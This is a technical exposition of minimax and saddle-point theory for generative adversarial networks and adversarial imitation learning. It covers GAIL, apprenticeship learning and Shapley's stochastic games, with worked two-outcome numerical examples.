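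$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) interprets this formula as a conditional probability. If a fair coin toss determines whether we draw a real example or a generated one, D\*(x) is the probability that the example is real, given that we drew x.

To see what the generator faces, let m be the average of the two distributions. Then D\* is $p_{\text{data}}/2m$ and 1 − D\* is $p_g/2m$. Putting these into V gives

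$$\max_D V(p_g,D)=-\log 4+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m).$$

KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$. It is never negative and is zero only when p = q. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the data and the generator. This divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for distributions with no outputs in common. Against the best discriminator, the payoff therefore ranges from −log 4, about −1.386, to 0. It reaches its minimum only when the generator reproduces the data distribution.

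Now let the discriminator commit first. The generator responds by putting all its probability on the output with the highest score, so the discriminator gets

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\log\bigl(1-\max_x D(x)\bigr).$$

Raising every lower score to the highest one increases the left-hand term and leaves the other unchanged. The discriminator should therefore give every output the same score c, as Flokas and colleagues show. The objective then equals log c + log(1 − c), which is largest at c = 1/2, where it is again −log 4.

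We can also verify the saddle point without a minimax theorem. If the generator matches the data distribution, no discriminator can raise V above −log 4. If the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, V equals −log 4 for every generator. The duality gap of this pair is therefore zero, which makes the pair a saddle point.

### An example with two pictures

Suppose there are only two possible pictures, a cat and a dog. The data contain 70% cats and 30% dogs, while the generator currently produces 40% cats and 60% dogs. The optimal discriminator gives cats a score of 0.7/1.1, about 0.636, and dogs a score of 0.3/0.9, about 0.333. The payoff is

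$$0.7\log\tfrac{7}{11}+0.3\log\tfrac13+0.4\log\tfrac{4}{11}+0.6\log\tfrac23\approx-1.294.$$

We now hold this discriminator fixed and let the generator improve against it. Each cat adds log(4/11), about −1.012, to the generator's part of the payoff, while each dog adds log(2/3), about −0.405. The payoff therefore falls as the share of cats rises, so the generator's best response is to produce only cats.

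| Generator | Payoff against the frozen discriminator | Payoff against a new optimal discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 40% cats, 60% dogs | −1.294 | −1.294 |
| 70% cats, 30% dogs | −1.476 | −1.386 |
| 100% cats | −1.658 | −1.152 |

Because the scores are frozen, the generator passes through the correct distribution and continues until it produces only cats. It ends up worse than it started, since a new discriminator would raise the payoff to −1.152. The original pair has a duality gap of −1.294 − (−1.658), or about 0.364.

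### Recovering one player's strategy from the other's

Freezing a better discriminator does not avoid this, because the optimal one is even less informative. It gives cats and dogs the same score of 1/2, so every generator gets −log 4 against it, including the data distribution, the all-cats generator and the all-dogs generator. Every generator is therefore a best response, and no one could work out from this discriminator alone how common cats are in the data. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, makes the same point for any data distribution on a compact set.

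The min-max and max-min problems have the same value, but a generator that is a best response to the optimal discriminator may be a poor solution to the min-max problem. Minimax equality therefore does not justify solving the max-min problem for a discriminator and then training a generator against it.

If a generator matches the data, its best discriminator scores 1/2 on everything that occurs in the data. These scores are the unique best response there because V is strictly concave in them. V is only linear in $p_g$, so the generator's best response to a discriminator need not be unique. Adding a strictly convex penalty on $p_g$ would make it unique, and some objectives for policies include such a penalty.

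Even in this direction, there is an exception for outputs that never occur in the data. If the data contain only cats and the generator matches them, the discriminator's score for dogs has no effect on the payoff, so 0.9 is as good as 1/2. But with a score of 0.9, a generator that switched to dogs would lower the payoff from −1.386 to log 0.5 + log 0.1, about −3.0. A saddle point therefore needs a score of at most 1/2 for dogs. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the solution as a discriminator equal to 1/2 everywhere. *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) makes the weaker claim that it equals 1/2 *almost everywhere* under the data distribution, meaning everywhere except on a set of outputs with probability zero in the data. A saddle discriminator with scores below 1/2 on outputs that never occur in the data would show which outputs do occur, but not how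 often.

A limit on the generator can make the frozen discriminator informative again. Flokas and colleagues consider a generator that must choose from a convex, compact set of distributions that doesn't include the data distribution. At the saddle point, the generator has the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the data that the set allows, and the discriminator is D\* for that generator. For example, if the generator may produce at most 50% cats, its best choice is exactly 50%. The discriminator's scores are then about 0.583 for cats and 0.375 for dogs, and the value is about −1.344. Against this discriminator, once frozen, the generator does best by producing as many cats as the cap allows, which is the correct 50%. Without the cap, the same scores would again lead it to produce only cats.

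Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, trained three standard GAN designs on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then fixed the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases the payoff fell quickly and the pictures lost their quality. The fall in the payoff shows that the trained pairs were not saddle points, even locally. The loss of quality is less conclusive, because even against a discriminator from a saddle point, a generator can produce worse pictures without raising the payoff. But both results are what we would expect from the two-picture example.

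### Mode collapse as a max-min problem

A generator suffers from *mode collapse* when it maps many different noise inputs to the same output or a few similar ones. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For instance, many of the generated pictures may show the same dog. Goodfellow suggests that collapse may arise because the max-min solution differs from the min-max solution. Simultaneous gradient descent does not clearly favour either order. Researchers use it hoping to solve the min-max problem, "but it often behaves like max min".

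Over all distributions, the min-max and max-min problems both have the value −log 4, so this explanation must depend on how each problem treats a collapsed generator. In the min-max problem, the discriminator can respond to the collapse, so the all-cats generator gets −1.152, which is worse than the minimum of −1.386. The max-min problem never penalises collapse, because the generator chooses last. If one output has the highest score, the generator's unique best response is to produce only that output, and if all scores are equal, a collapsed generator does as well as any other.

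Barnett notes that several earlier papers asserted without proof that producing only a top-scoring output is a best response. Barnett proves this for a continuous D on a compact set of outputs.

If both players in the two-picture game respond optimally in turn, the generator never settles. When the generator produces only cats, the best discriminator scores cats 7/17 and dogs 1, so the generator switches to dogs. The discriminator then scores cats 1 and dogs 3/13, so the generator switches back. (Scores of exactly 1 require allowing the discriminator to output the end points 0 and 1.) The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows a similar pattern from an experiment by Metz and colleagues, in which the data form several clusters in a plane. The generator covers one cluster at a time and moves to another when the discriminator has learned to reject it.

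Metz and colleagues also tested a remedy that supports Goodfellow's explanation. In an *unrolled* GAN, the generator's gradient accounts for how the discriminator would change over its next few updates, which restores part of the inner maximum. Fully maximising over the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, but ten or fewer noticeably reduced the loss of clusters. In the tutorial, Goodfellow considers it unlikely that the Jensen-Shannon divergence causes the collapse, which is another common explanation, because GANs that approximately minimise a different divergence collapse too.

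### Other divergences and unbounded scores

The 2014 objective is one of a large family. An *f-divergence* compares two distributions by means of a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

$$D_f(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)=\sum_x p_g(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right).$$

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed that any f-divergence can serve to train a generator. The payoff is

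$$V(p_g,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f^*(D(x))],$$

where D(x) is now a score that need not lie between 0 and 1. The function $f^*(t)=\sup_u\,(ut-f(u))$ is the *convex conjugate* of f, and it is always convex. The payoff is therefore linear in $p_g$ and concave in D, as before. Conjugation also works in reverse, so that $f(u)=\sup_t\,(ut-f^*(t))$. Applying this to each output, with $u=p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_g(x)$, shows that the best payoff for the discriminator is exactly $D_f$. Where f is differentiable, the best score is f′(u).

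Taking f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to the generator, with $f^*(t)=e^{t-1}$. For the generator with 40% cats, the best scores are about 1.56 for cats and 0.31 for dogs, and the payoff is about 0.184.

The saddle point has the same form for every differentiable f. If the generator matches the data, the payoff is the average of D(x) − f\*(D(x)), which is never more than f(1) = 0. If the discriminator gives every output the score f′(1), the payoff is 0 for every generator, so again the optimal generator cannot be identified from the optimal discriminator alone.

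The scores can now be unbounded, which Fan's theorem allows, but some generators may have no best discriminator. Suppose that the data contain dogs and the generator never produces one. Under the 2014 objective, a higher score for dogs is always better, but the score must stay below 1. If the generator and the data have no output in common, V can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. Allowing scores of 0 and 1 would give such generators a best discriminator, but it would make the payoff infinite elsewhere. Under the Kullback-Leibler objective, the supremum itself is infinite, because the discriminator can keep raising its score for dogs without any penalty.

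The two values are still equal in both cases, since Fan's theorem guarantees an optimal strategy only for the generator. If every available generator leaves out dogs, the two Kullback-Leibler values are equal but infinite, so the objective can no longer be used to tell a good generator from a bad one. To rule out infinite values when the generator cannot match the data, Flokas and colleagues require that f(u)/u approach a finite limit as u grows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence satisfies this condition, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence does not.

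### Wasserstein objectives

The Wasserstein GAN replaces the ratio of probabilities with a notion of distance between outputs. Its discriminator may be any *1-Lipschitz* function, meaning that the scores of two outputs never differ by more than the distance between them. The payoff is

$$V(p_g,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[D(x)].$$

Its maximum over D is the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The maximum equals this distance by Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, a theorem that Barnett proves for compact spaces.

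These objectives fit the minimax theorems better than the 2014 objective does. V is linear in each player's choice. Adding a constant to D does not change V, so we can require D to be zero at one chosen output. If the set of outputs is compact, the 1-Lipschitz functions that meet this requirement form a compact convex set. Both players then have optimal strategies, and every generator has a best discriminator.

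But it is even harder to recover one player's strategy from the other's. If the generator matches the data, V is 0 for every discriminator, so knowing the optimal generator gives no information about the optimal discriminator. Conversely, a constant discriminator is optimal, and every generator is a best response to it. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that, for the 2014, f-divergence and Wasserstein objectives, a generator matching the data is in equilibrium with some constant discriminator.

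Zhao illustrates the advantage of the Wasserstein distance with points on a line. Every real example is the number 0, and the generator always produces the number t. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every t other than 0, and it drops to 0 at t = 0. It therefore gives a generator at t = 0.5 no indication of which way to move. The Wasserstein distance is |t|, which shrinks steadily as t approaches 0. The drop in the Jensen-Shannon divergence does not affect minimax equality, because it is compatible with lower semicontinuity. So the min-max and max-min values can be equal even when the objective gives the generator no useful gradient.

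The Wasserstein discriminator indicates which direction the generator should move, but not where it should stop. For a generator at 0.5, D(x) = −x is optimal, and the payoff is 0.5. Suppose this discriminator is held fixed and the generator can produce numbers between −1 and 1. As the generator moves left, the payoff falls to 0 at x = 0, where the data lie, and then to −1 at x = −1, which is twice as far from the data as the generator's starting point. If the generator could produce any real number, it would have no best response. Zhao warns that the Wasserstein objective does not remove mode collapse or make training a convex problem.

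### Whether the strategy sets are too large for the theorem

Von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games does not apply to some GAN objectives, because no finite list of strategies spans either player's set. A list spans a set if every strategy in the set is a mixture of strategies on the list. Introductory accounts sometimes conclude that no minimax theorem applies to GANs, but this argument does not rule out theorems other than von Neumann's, and it does not hold for every GAN objective.

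There are $256^{784}$ possible grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. This number is finite, and every distribution over such pictures is a mixture of single pictures, so the generator's set consists of all mixtures of a finite list. For some objectives, the same is true of the discriminator's set. The course notes from Princeton University start from a discriminator that answers only yes or no. Its greatest possible advantage in telling two distributions apart is their *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With N possible pictures there are $2^N$ such discriminators, so the finite theorem applies exactly as von Neumann proved it. The theorem also covers Wasserstein objectives over finitely many pictures. Once the score of one picture is fixed at zero, the 1-Lipschitz functions form a region with finitely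 many corners, and every function in it is a mixture of those corners.

The finite minimax theorem does not cover the 2014 objective, because V is curved in D, so the value of V at the average of two discriminators is generally not the average of its values at each. Fan's theorem does cover it, as shown in the opening argument.

If brightness can take any value between 0 and 1, the generator's set is still compact in the weak topology that Glicksberg used, but V can fail to be lower semicontinuous in $p_g$. Suppose the outputs are numbers and D gives 0.1 to the number 0 and 0.9 to every other number. A generator that always produces 1/k contributes log 0.1, about −2.3, to the payoff. As k grows, this generator approaches one that always produces 0, which contributes log 0.9, about −0.1. The payoff at the limit is higher than the payoffs leading to it, which lower semicontinuity does not allow.

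Requiring D to be continuous, with values strictly between 0 and 1, removes this problem, so Fan's theorem applies. This restriction does not change the min-max value, because for any given generator a continuous discriminator can come arbitrarily close to the best payoff. When the data distribution is available to the generator, Fan's theorem is unnecessary, because one can check the saddle point directly, without topology. The check also doesn't require the distributions to have densities. This is useful because, as Zhao points out, a network that turns a few noise variables into a large picture usually produces a distribution concentrated on a thin surface, which has no density.

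The trouble with unrestricted discriminators arises instead because training uses a finite set of examples in place of the true data distribution. At the saddle point, the generator reproduces the training pictures, each with the frequency it has in the training set. Farnia and Ozdaglar consider this equilibrium of little interest for learning because the generator overfits. A generator that perfectly matched a continuous true distribution would do much worse, because it would almost never produce an exact copy of a training picture. A discriminator could therefore give training pictures scores arbitrarily close to 1 and all other pictures scores arbitrarily close to 0. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would be log 2, giving the generator a payoff of 0, its worst possible result.

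## Adversarial objectives over policies

A picture generator makes a single choice, a whole picture, and its payoff is linear in the probabilities of the possible pictures. A policy makes many choices in a row, and each one affects the situations it reaches later. The probability of a sequence of actions is a product with one factor per step, which is generally neither convex nor concave in the action probabilities. The theorems of Fan and Sion still cover policies if one describes a policy by how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there, instead of by its action probabilities.

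### Two ways to combine policies

Suppose a policy takes action a at the first step with probability x and action b at the second step with probability y. The discriminator assigns a loss of 1 if the policy takes a and then b, and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is xy. This is 1 for the policy (x, y) = (1, 1) and 0 for the policy (0, 0).

One way to combine them is to flip a coin before the first step and follow the chosen policy throughout, which has an expected cost of 1/2. Another is to average their action probabilities, which gives the policy (1/2, 1/2). This policy is equivalent to flipping a new coin at each step, so it takes a and then b only a quarter of the time, and its expected cost is 1/4.

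Averaging action probabilities can also raise the expected cost. The policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) never incur the cost, but their average is again (1/2, 1/2), which has an expected cost of 1/4. Since the expected cost is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, it is not even quasi-convex in x and y.

A single policy can reproduce the coin flip if it can see its own first action. It takes a with probability 1/2, then takes b if and only if it took a. Averaging (1, 1) and (0, 0) would instead give b a probability of 1/2 after a. The correct probability there is 1, because only (1, 1) ever takes a, and it always takes b next.

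The same is true of two-token text. Suppose one language model always writes "good morning" and another always writes "sweet dreams", and the second would put "dreams" after any first word. Picking one of the models at the start, with equal probability, produces "good morning" half the time. Averaging their next-token probabilities instead produces "good morning" only a quarter of the time, and "good dreams" just as often. A single model can match the random choice between models exactly if it starts with "good" or "sweet" equally often, then writes "morning" after "good" and "dreams" after "sweet".

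### Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state s and action a:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s under the policy, and $s_t$ is the state at step t. The discount factor γ < 1 gives later steps less weight. If c(s,a) is the cost of taking a in s, the expected discounted total cost is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, which is linear in $\rho_\pi$.

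In the two-step example no discount is necessary, and the occupancy measures are as follows.

| State and action | Policy (1, 1) | Policy (0, 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, a | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Start, not a | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| After a, b | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| After a, not b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After not a, b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After not a, not b | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Dividing each entry in the last column by the total for its state gives a policy. This policy chooses a with probability 1/2 at the start and b with probability 1 after a, so the event again has probability 1/2.

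Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because a policy can only be in a state if it starts there or arrives from another. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state the condition for finitely many states and actions. For every state s,

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and P(s|s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. These constraints are linear, so any average of two occupancy measures also satisfies them, and the set of occupancy measures is convex. It is closed, and it is bounded because the entries always sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. It is therefore compact.

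Ho and Ermon also quote a theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire that policies and occupancy measures match one to one, with

$$\pi_\rho(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

The formula leaves the policy undefined in states it never visits, but its behaviour there has no effect on the cost.

This change of variables preserves each policy's payoff against each cost function, so the min-max and max-min values stay the same. Fan's theorem can also be applied without the new variables. For any two policies, the policy recovered from the average of their occupancy measures has exactly the average of their costs under every cost function, which satisfies Fan's convexity condition.

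### Apprenticeship learning as a game

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a program to learn tasks such as highway driving from an expert's demonstrations, because few people could write down an exact reward for driving well. They assumed that the reward in each state is a weighted sum w·φ(s) of k known features, such as whether the car has just hit another one. The weights w are unknown. If μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π, the policy's expected reward is w·μ(π). To keep the policy as the minimiser, let the payoff be its shortfall against the expert,

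$$V(\pi,w)=w\cdot\mu_E-w\cdot\mu(\pi),$$

where $\mu_E$ lists the expert's feature totals. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a list that contains one arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, for which the expert beats the best policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is at most some small ε.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list and return to step 2.

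When the algorithm stops, for every w some policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. However, that policy may differ for each w, and the true w is unknown. The margin in step 2 is a max-min value, since the weights are chosen first, and then the best policy on the list for those weights. If policies can be mixed, minimax equality makes the margin equal to the min-max value, which is the smallest distance between $\mu_E$ and the feature totals of any mixture. A single mixture is therefore within ε of the expert for every w.

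Abbeel and Ng find this mixture geometrically, by separating the expert's point from the others. To use the mixture, one draws a policy at the start of each run and follows it throughout, as in the coin flip above. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies, and the number of rounds grows no faster than k log k. The guarantee covers only the reward the policy earns, since the learned weights may differ from the true ones. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues describe the task in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* as finding the point nearest to the expert's in a polytope, a flat-sided region containing all mixtures of the deterministic policies' feature totals.

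In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, applied von Neumann's theorem directly. They required the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so that a choice of w is a probability distribution over features. The apprentice chooses a distribution over the deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. The game is then a table with one entry for each feature and policy. Syed and Schapire let the apprentice maximise. With the signs reversed, their argument is short:

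1. If w comes first, the apprentice can answer with an optimal policy for that reward.
2. Every decision problem of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so the apprentice does at least as well as the expert. The max-min value is at most 0.
3. By von Neumann's theorem the min-max value is also at most 0. Hence one mixed policy does at least as well as the expert whatever w is.

The value can be below 0, in which case the apprentice beats the expert for every permitted reward. This is possible because non-negative weights encode prior knowledge that more of each feature is better. Syed and Schapire tested their method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while the apprentice trained with Syed and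 Schapire's method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced all of this behavior, but Syed and Schapire's apprentice drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. If the designer does not know whether a feature is good or bad and includes it with both signs, the value returns to 0 and the method imitates the expert.

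The table is usually far too large to solve by linear programming. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, more than a million. Syed and Schapire therefore use repeated play. In each round, the algorithm computes an optimal policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. It returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, and the number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of k.

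At least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee on its own, but which one depends on the true reward. Averaging the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture gives the occupancy measure of a single policy, which can be found without knowing that reward. This policy has the same feature totals as the mixture, so it meets the guarantee for every w.

### From a learned cost to a policy

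*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a cost or reward function from an expert's behaviour, and reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that function. In game terms, the first stage solves the max-min problem for the cost, and the second finds a best response to that cost. This procedure fails for image generators because every generator is a best response to the optimal discriminator. Ho and Ermon proved that the procedure succeeds for policies when the payoff includes an entropy term.

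The *causal entropy* H(π) is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) over the actions taken, and it is larger for more random policies. Ho and Ermon let the cost c be any function of state and action, with a convex penalty ψ(c). Their payoff, in which the policy minimises and the cost maximises, is

$$L(\rho,c)=-\bar H(\rho)-\psi(c)+\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\bigr)c(s,a).$$

Here $\bar H(\rho)$ is the entropy of the policy that matches ρ, and $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. Their Proposition 3.2 states that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning gives the policy that minimises

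$$-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E),$$

where ψ\* is the convex conjugate of ψ. By the definition of the conjugate, this expression is the maximum of L over c. The proposition therefore equates the min-max policy with the best response to the max-min cost. The proof goes as follows.

1. The policy's set, all occupancy measures, is convex and compact.
2. The cost's set, all real functions of state and action, is convex but unbounded, so it is not compact. One compact side is enough.
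3. For fixed c, L is convex in ρ, because $-\bar H$ is convex and the rest is linear. For fixed ρ, L is concave in c, because ψ is convex and the rest is linear.
4. The min-max and max-min values are therefore equal.
5. Let $\rho_A$ attain the outer minimum and $\tilde c$ the outer maximum. Since the values are equal, the two form a saddle point, and $\rho_A$ is a best response to $\tilde c$.
6. The function $-\bar H$ is strictly convex, so $\tilde c$ has only one best response. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ finds a best response, which must be $\rho_A$.
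7. Only one policy has the occupancy measure $\rho_A$, up to its behaviour in states it never visits.

Only steps 6 and 7 go beyond minimax equality, and step 6 needs the entropy term. Suppose ψ is zero and a policy makes a single decision, left or right, with the expert going left 80% of the time. If the learned cost of going right exceeds that of going left by r, the entropy term makes the best response go left with probability $1/(1+e^{-r})$. The optimal cost has r = log 4, about 1.39, which makes this probability 80%. Without the entropy term, the optimal cost would have r = 0, and every policy would be a best response to it.

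The proof assumes that a maximising cost exists, which is not guaranteed because the set of costs is not compact. If the expert always goes left, the payoff keeps rising as r grows, and no finite r attains the supremum. The two values are still equal, but the first stage has no cost to pass to the second. *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) uses a different entropy, the expected discounted sum of (1 − π(a|s))/2. This entropy is also strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so the same argument applies. When it has weight α, a best response can give an action probability zero. Any r of at least α makes the policy always go left, so a finite cost can explain a deterministic expert.

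The choice of ψ determines the imitation method. If ψ is constant, the policy must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Ho and Ermon consider this useless in large environments, where a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs and exact matching would require the policy never to visit them. If ψ is zero on a chosen class of costs and infinite elsewhere, the result is apprenticeship learning with an added entropy term. If the class is small, however, a policy can do better than the expert on every cost in it without behaving like the expert.

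### The adversarial version and its results

Ho and Ermon's own choice of ψ leads back to the 2014 GAN objective. It allows only negative costs, which one can write as c = log(1 − D) for a score D between 0 and 1. The penalty is the expert's expected discounted total of −log D − log(1 − D). Putting this into L, apart from the entropy, cancels the terms in log(1 − D) for the expert and leaves

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

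where the expectations are of discounted totals. (In the original, a score near 1 marks the policy and not the expert.) Against the best discriminator, the policy therefore minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to constants, minus λ times its entropy.

A positive λ makes the policy recoverable from the cost, but it also changes which policy is optimal. In the left-right example, the expert goes left 80% of the time, while the optimal policy does so about 76% of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 61% with λ = 1. The entropy term favors an even split, and the divergence changes so little near the expert's policy that even a small λ shifts the optimum.

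The practical algorithm, known as GAIL, alternates one gradient step on a discriminator network with one step on a policy network, rather than running the two stages in turn. It also limits how far each policy step may go. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid body walk. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on the true reward and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with three other methods. Behavioural cloning learns the expert's action in each state by supervised learning. The other two use the restricted costs from 2004 and 2007, labelled "feature matching" and "worst feature" in the table. Higher scores are better.

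| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Worst feature | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Walker, 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant, 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Reacher, 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | – | – | −67.2 |

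GAIL usually reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on the larger bodies it mostly did much better than the other methods. On Ant, both methods with restricted costs scored below the −70 of random actions, which fits the drawback of a small class of costs. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the other methods on the three simplest tasks, but their results include small exceptions. For example, on the mountain-car task with four demonstrations, feature matching scored −99.3 and GAIL −101.4.

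GAIL's clear failure was on Reacher, a task in which an arm reaches for a target. With four demonstrations, it scored below the −43 of random actions. An entropy weight of 0.001 raised its score to −32, still well below cloning. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero on every other task, so the uniqueness argument in step 6 does not apply to most of their results. The equality of values does not depend on that argument.

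GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. The humanoid run used 1,500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million pairs in total. Ho and Ermon report that the experts needed comparable amounts to learn from the true reward.

Later work changed parts of this design. Lee and colleagues reported higher average returns than earlier methods on four control tasks. The gain was clearest on Reacher with few demonstrations, where they found that GAIL often failed. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, criticised the occupancy measure because discounting makes the match depend mostly on early steps. With γ = 0.9, the steps after the first 50 carry about 0.5% of the total weight. A policy that behaves like the expert in the long run but takes longer to settle can therefore score badly. Jarboui and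 Perchet gave later states more weight, kept the saddle-point result, and reported better performance in several standard environments.

### Continuous states and neural policies

Ho and Ermon's proof assumes finitely many states and actions, but all nine of their tasks have continuous states. The set of occupancy measures is therefore infinite-dimensional, so being closed and bounded no longer makes it compact. Jarboui and Perchet assume compact sets of states and actions, continuous costs, and transitions that vary continuously with state and action. If positions or speeds are unbounded, the weight in an occupancy measure can move off to infinity, as probability does in the game of naming the larger number. Entropy is also a problem because it has no lower bound for continuous actions. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has an entropy of minus infinity, so its payoff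 is infinite.

The min and max can still be swapped when the expert is estimated from a finite number of demonstrations, because the proof treats $\rho_E$ as a fixed list of numbers and doesn't assume that a policy produces it. The estimate can still lead to a poor solution, as with exact matching.

Neural policies break the convexity in step 1. If a driver overtakes on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the averaged occupancy measure has two clusters of steering angles. A common kind of policy network outputs the mean and spread of a single bell curve, which cannot form two clusters and may put most of its probability on driving straight into the car ahead. Lee and colleagues found that such policies performed worse when the expert had several good ways to do a task, so they used a network that outputs a mixture of curves. A mixture helps in this case, but the occupancy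 measures that one network of fixed size can produce still need not form a convex set. Choosing one of several networks at random at the start of each run restores convexity, as in the 2004 method. For the discriminator, the payoff is concave in its scores but generally not in its weights.

Convexity can also fail in a small game if the policy cannot see the state. Suppose the policy in the two-step example forgets its first action, so it must choose x and y independently. The discriminator picks one of two cost functions, or a mixture of them. One equals 0 if the policy takes a and then b, the other equals 0 if it takes neither, and each equals 1 otherwise. A policy with memory can take both actions or neither, each with probability 1/2, for an expected cost of 1/2 under either function. Without memory, the probabilities of these two outcomes are xy and (1 − x)(1 − y), and the smaller is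 at most 1/4, so the min-max value is 3/4. If the discriminator commits first, the policy can choose the outcome more likely to have zero cost. The max-min value is therefore 1/2, and forgetting the first action creates a minimax gap of 1/4.

A saddle point can exist even when the payoff is not convex. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) proved this for one continuous setting in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*. In that setting, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, the cost is quadratic in both, and the policy multiplies the state by a matrix K. The payoff is not convex in K, but the expected cost is linear in two matrices that sum products of state entries and of action entries over time. These matrices play much the same role as an occupancy measure. With a bounded set of costs and a strongly convex penalty on them, the game has a unique saddle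 point, and alternating gradient steps of suitable size converge to it. Cai and colleagues present this as a small step and describe GAIL with deep networks as notoriously unstable in practice.

### When both players act

So far the discriminator has only scored what the policy does. In a *Markov game*, the opponent also acts, and the next state depends on both players' actions. Occupancy measures no longer solve the problem because the constraints on each player's occupancy measure depend on the other player's policy, so the players do not choose from two fixed sets.

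Lloyd Shapley proved in *Stochastic Games* (1953) that such games still have a value. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. The model has finitely many states and actions, both players see the current state and move at the same time, and after every move there is some chance that the game ends. A discount factor γ has the same effect as ending the game with probability 1 − γ at each step.

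Shapley's proof, which Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, sets out in modern notation, applies von Neumann's theorem to one state at a time:

1. Guess a value v(s) for every state.
2. For each state, write a table with one entry for each pair of actions. The entry is the immediate payoff plus γ times the expected guess for the next state.
3. Each table is a finite game, so it has a value in mixed strategies. Take these values as the new guesses.
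4. If no entry of a table changes by more than some amount, its value does not change by more than that amount either. The update therefore shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of guesses by a factor of at least 1/γ. The guesses converge to a single set that the update leaves unchanged.
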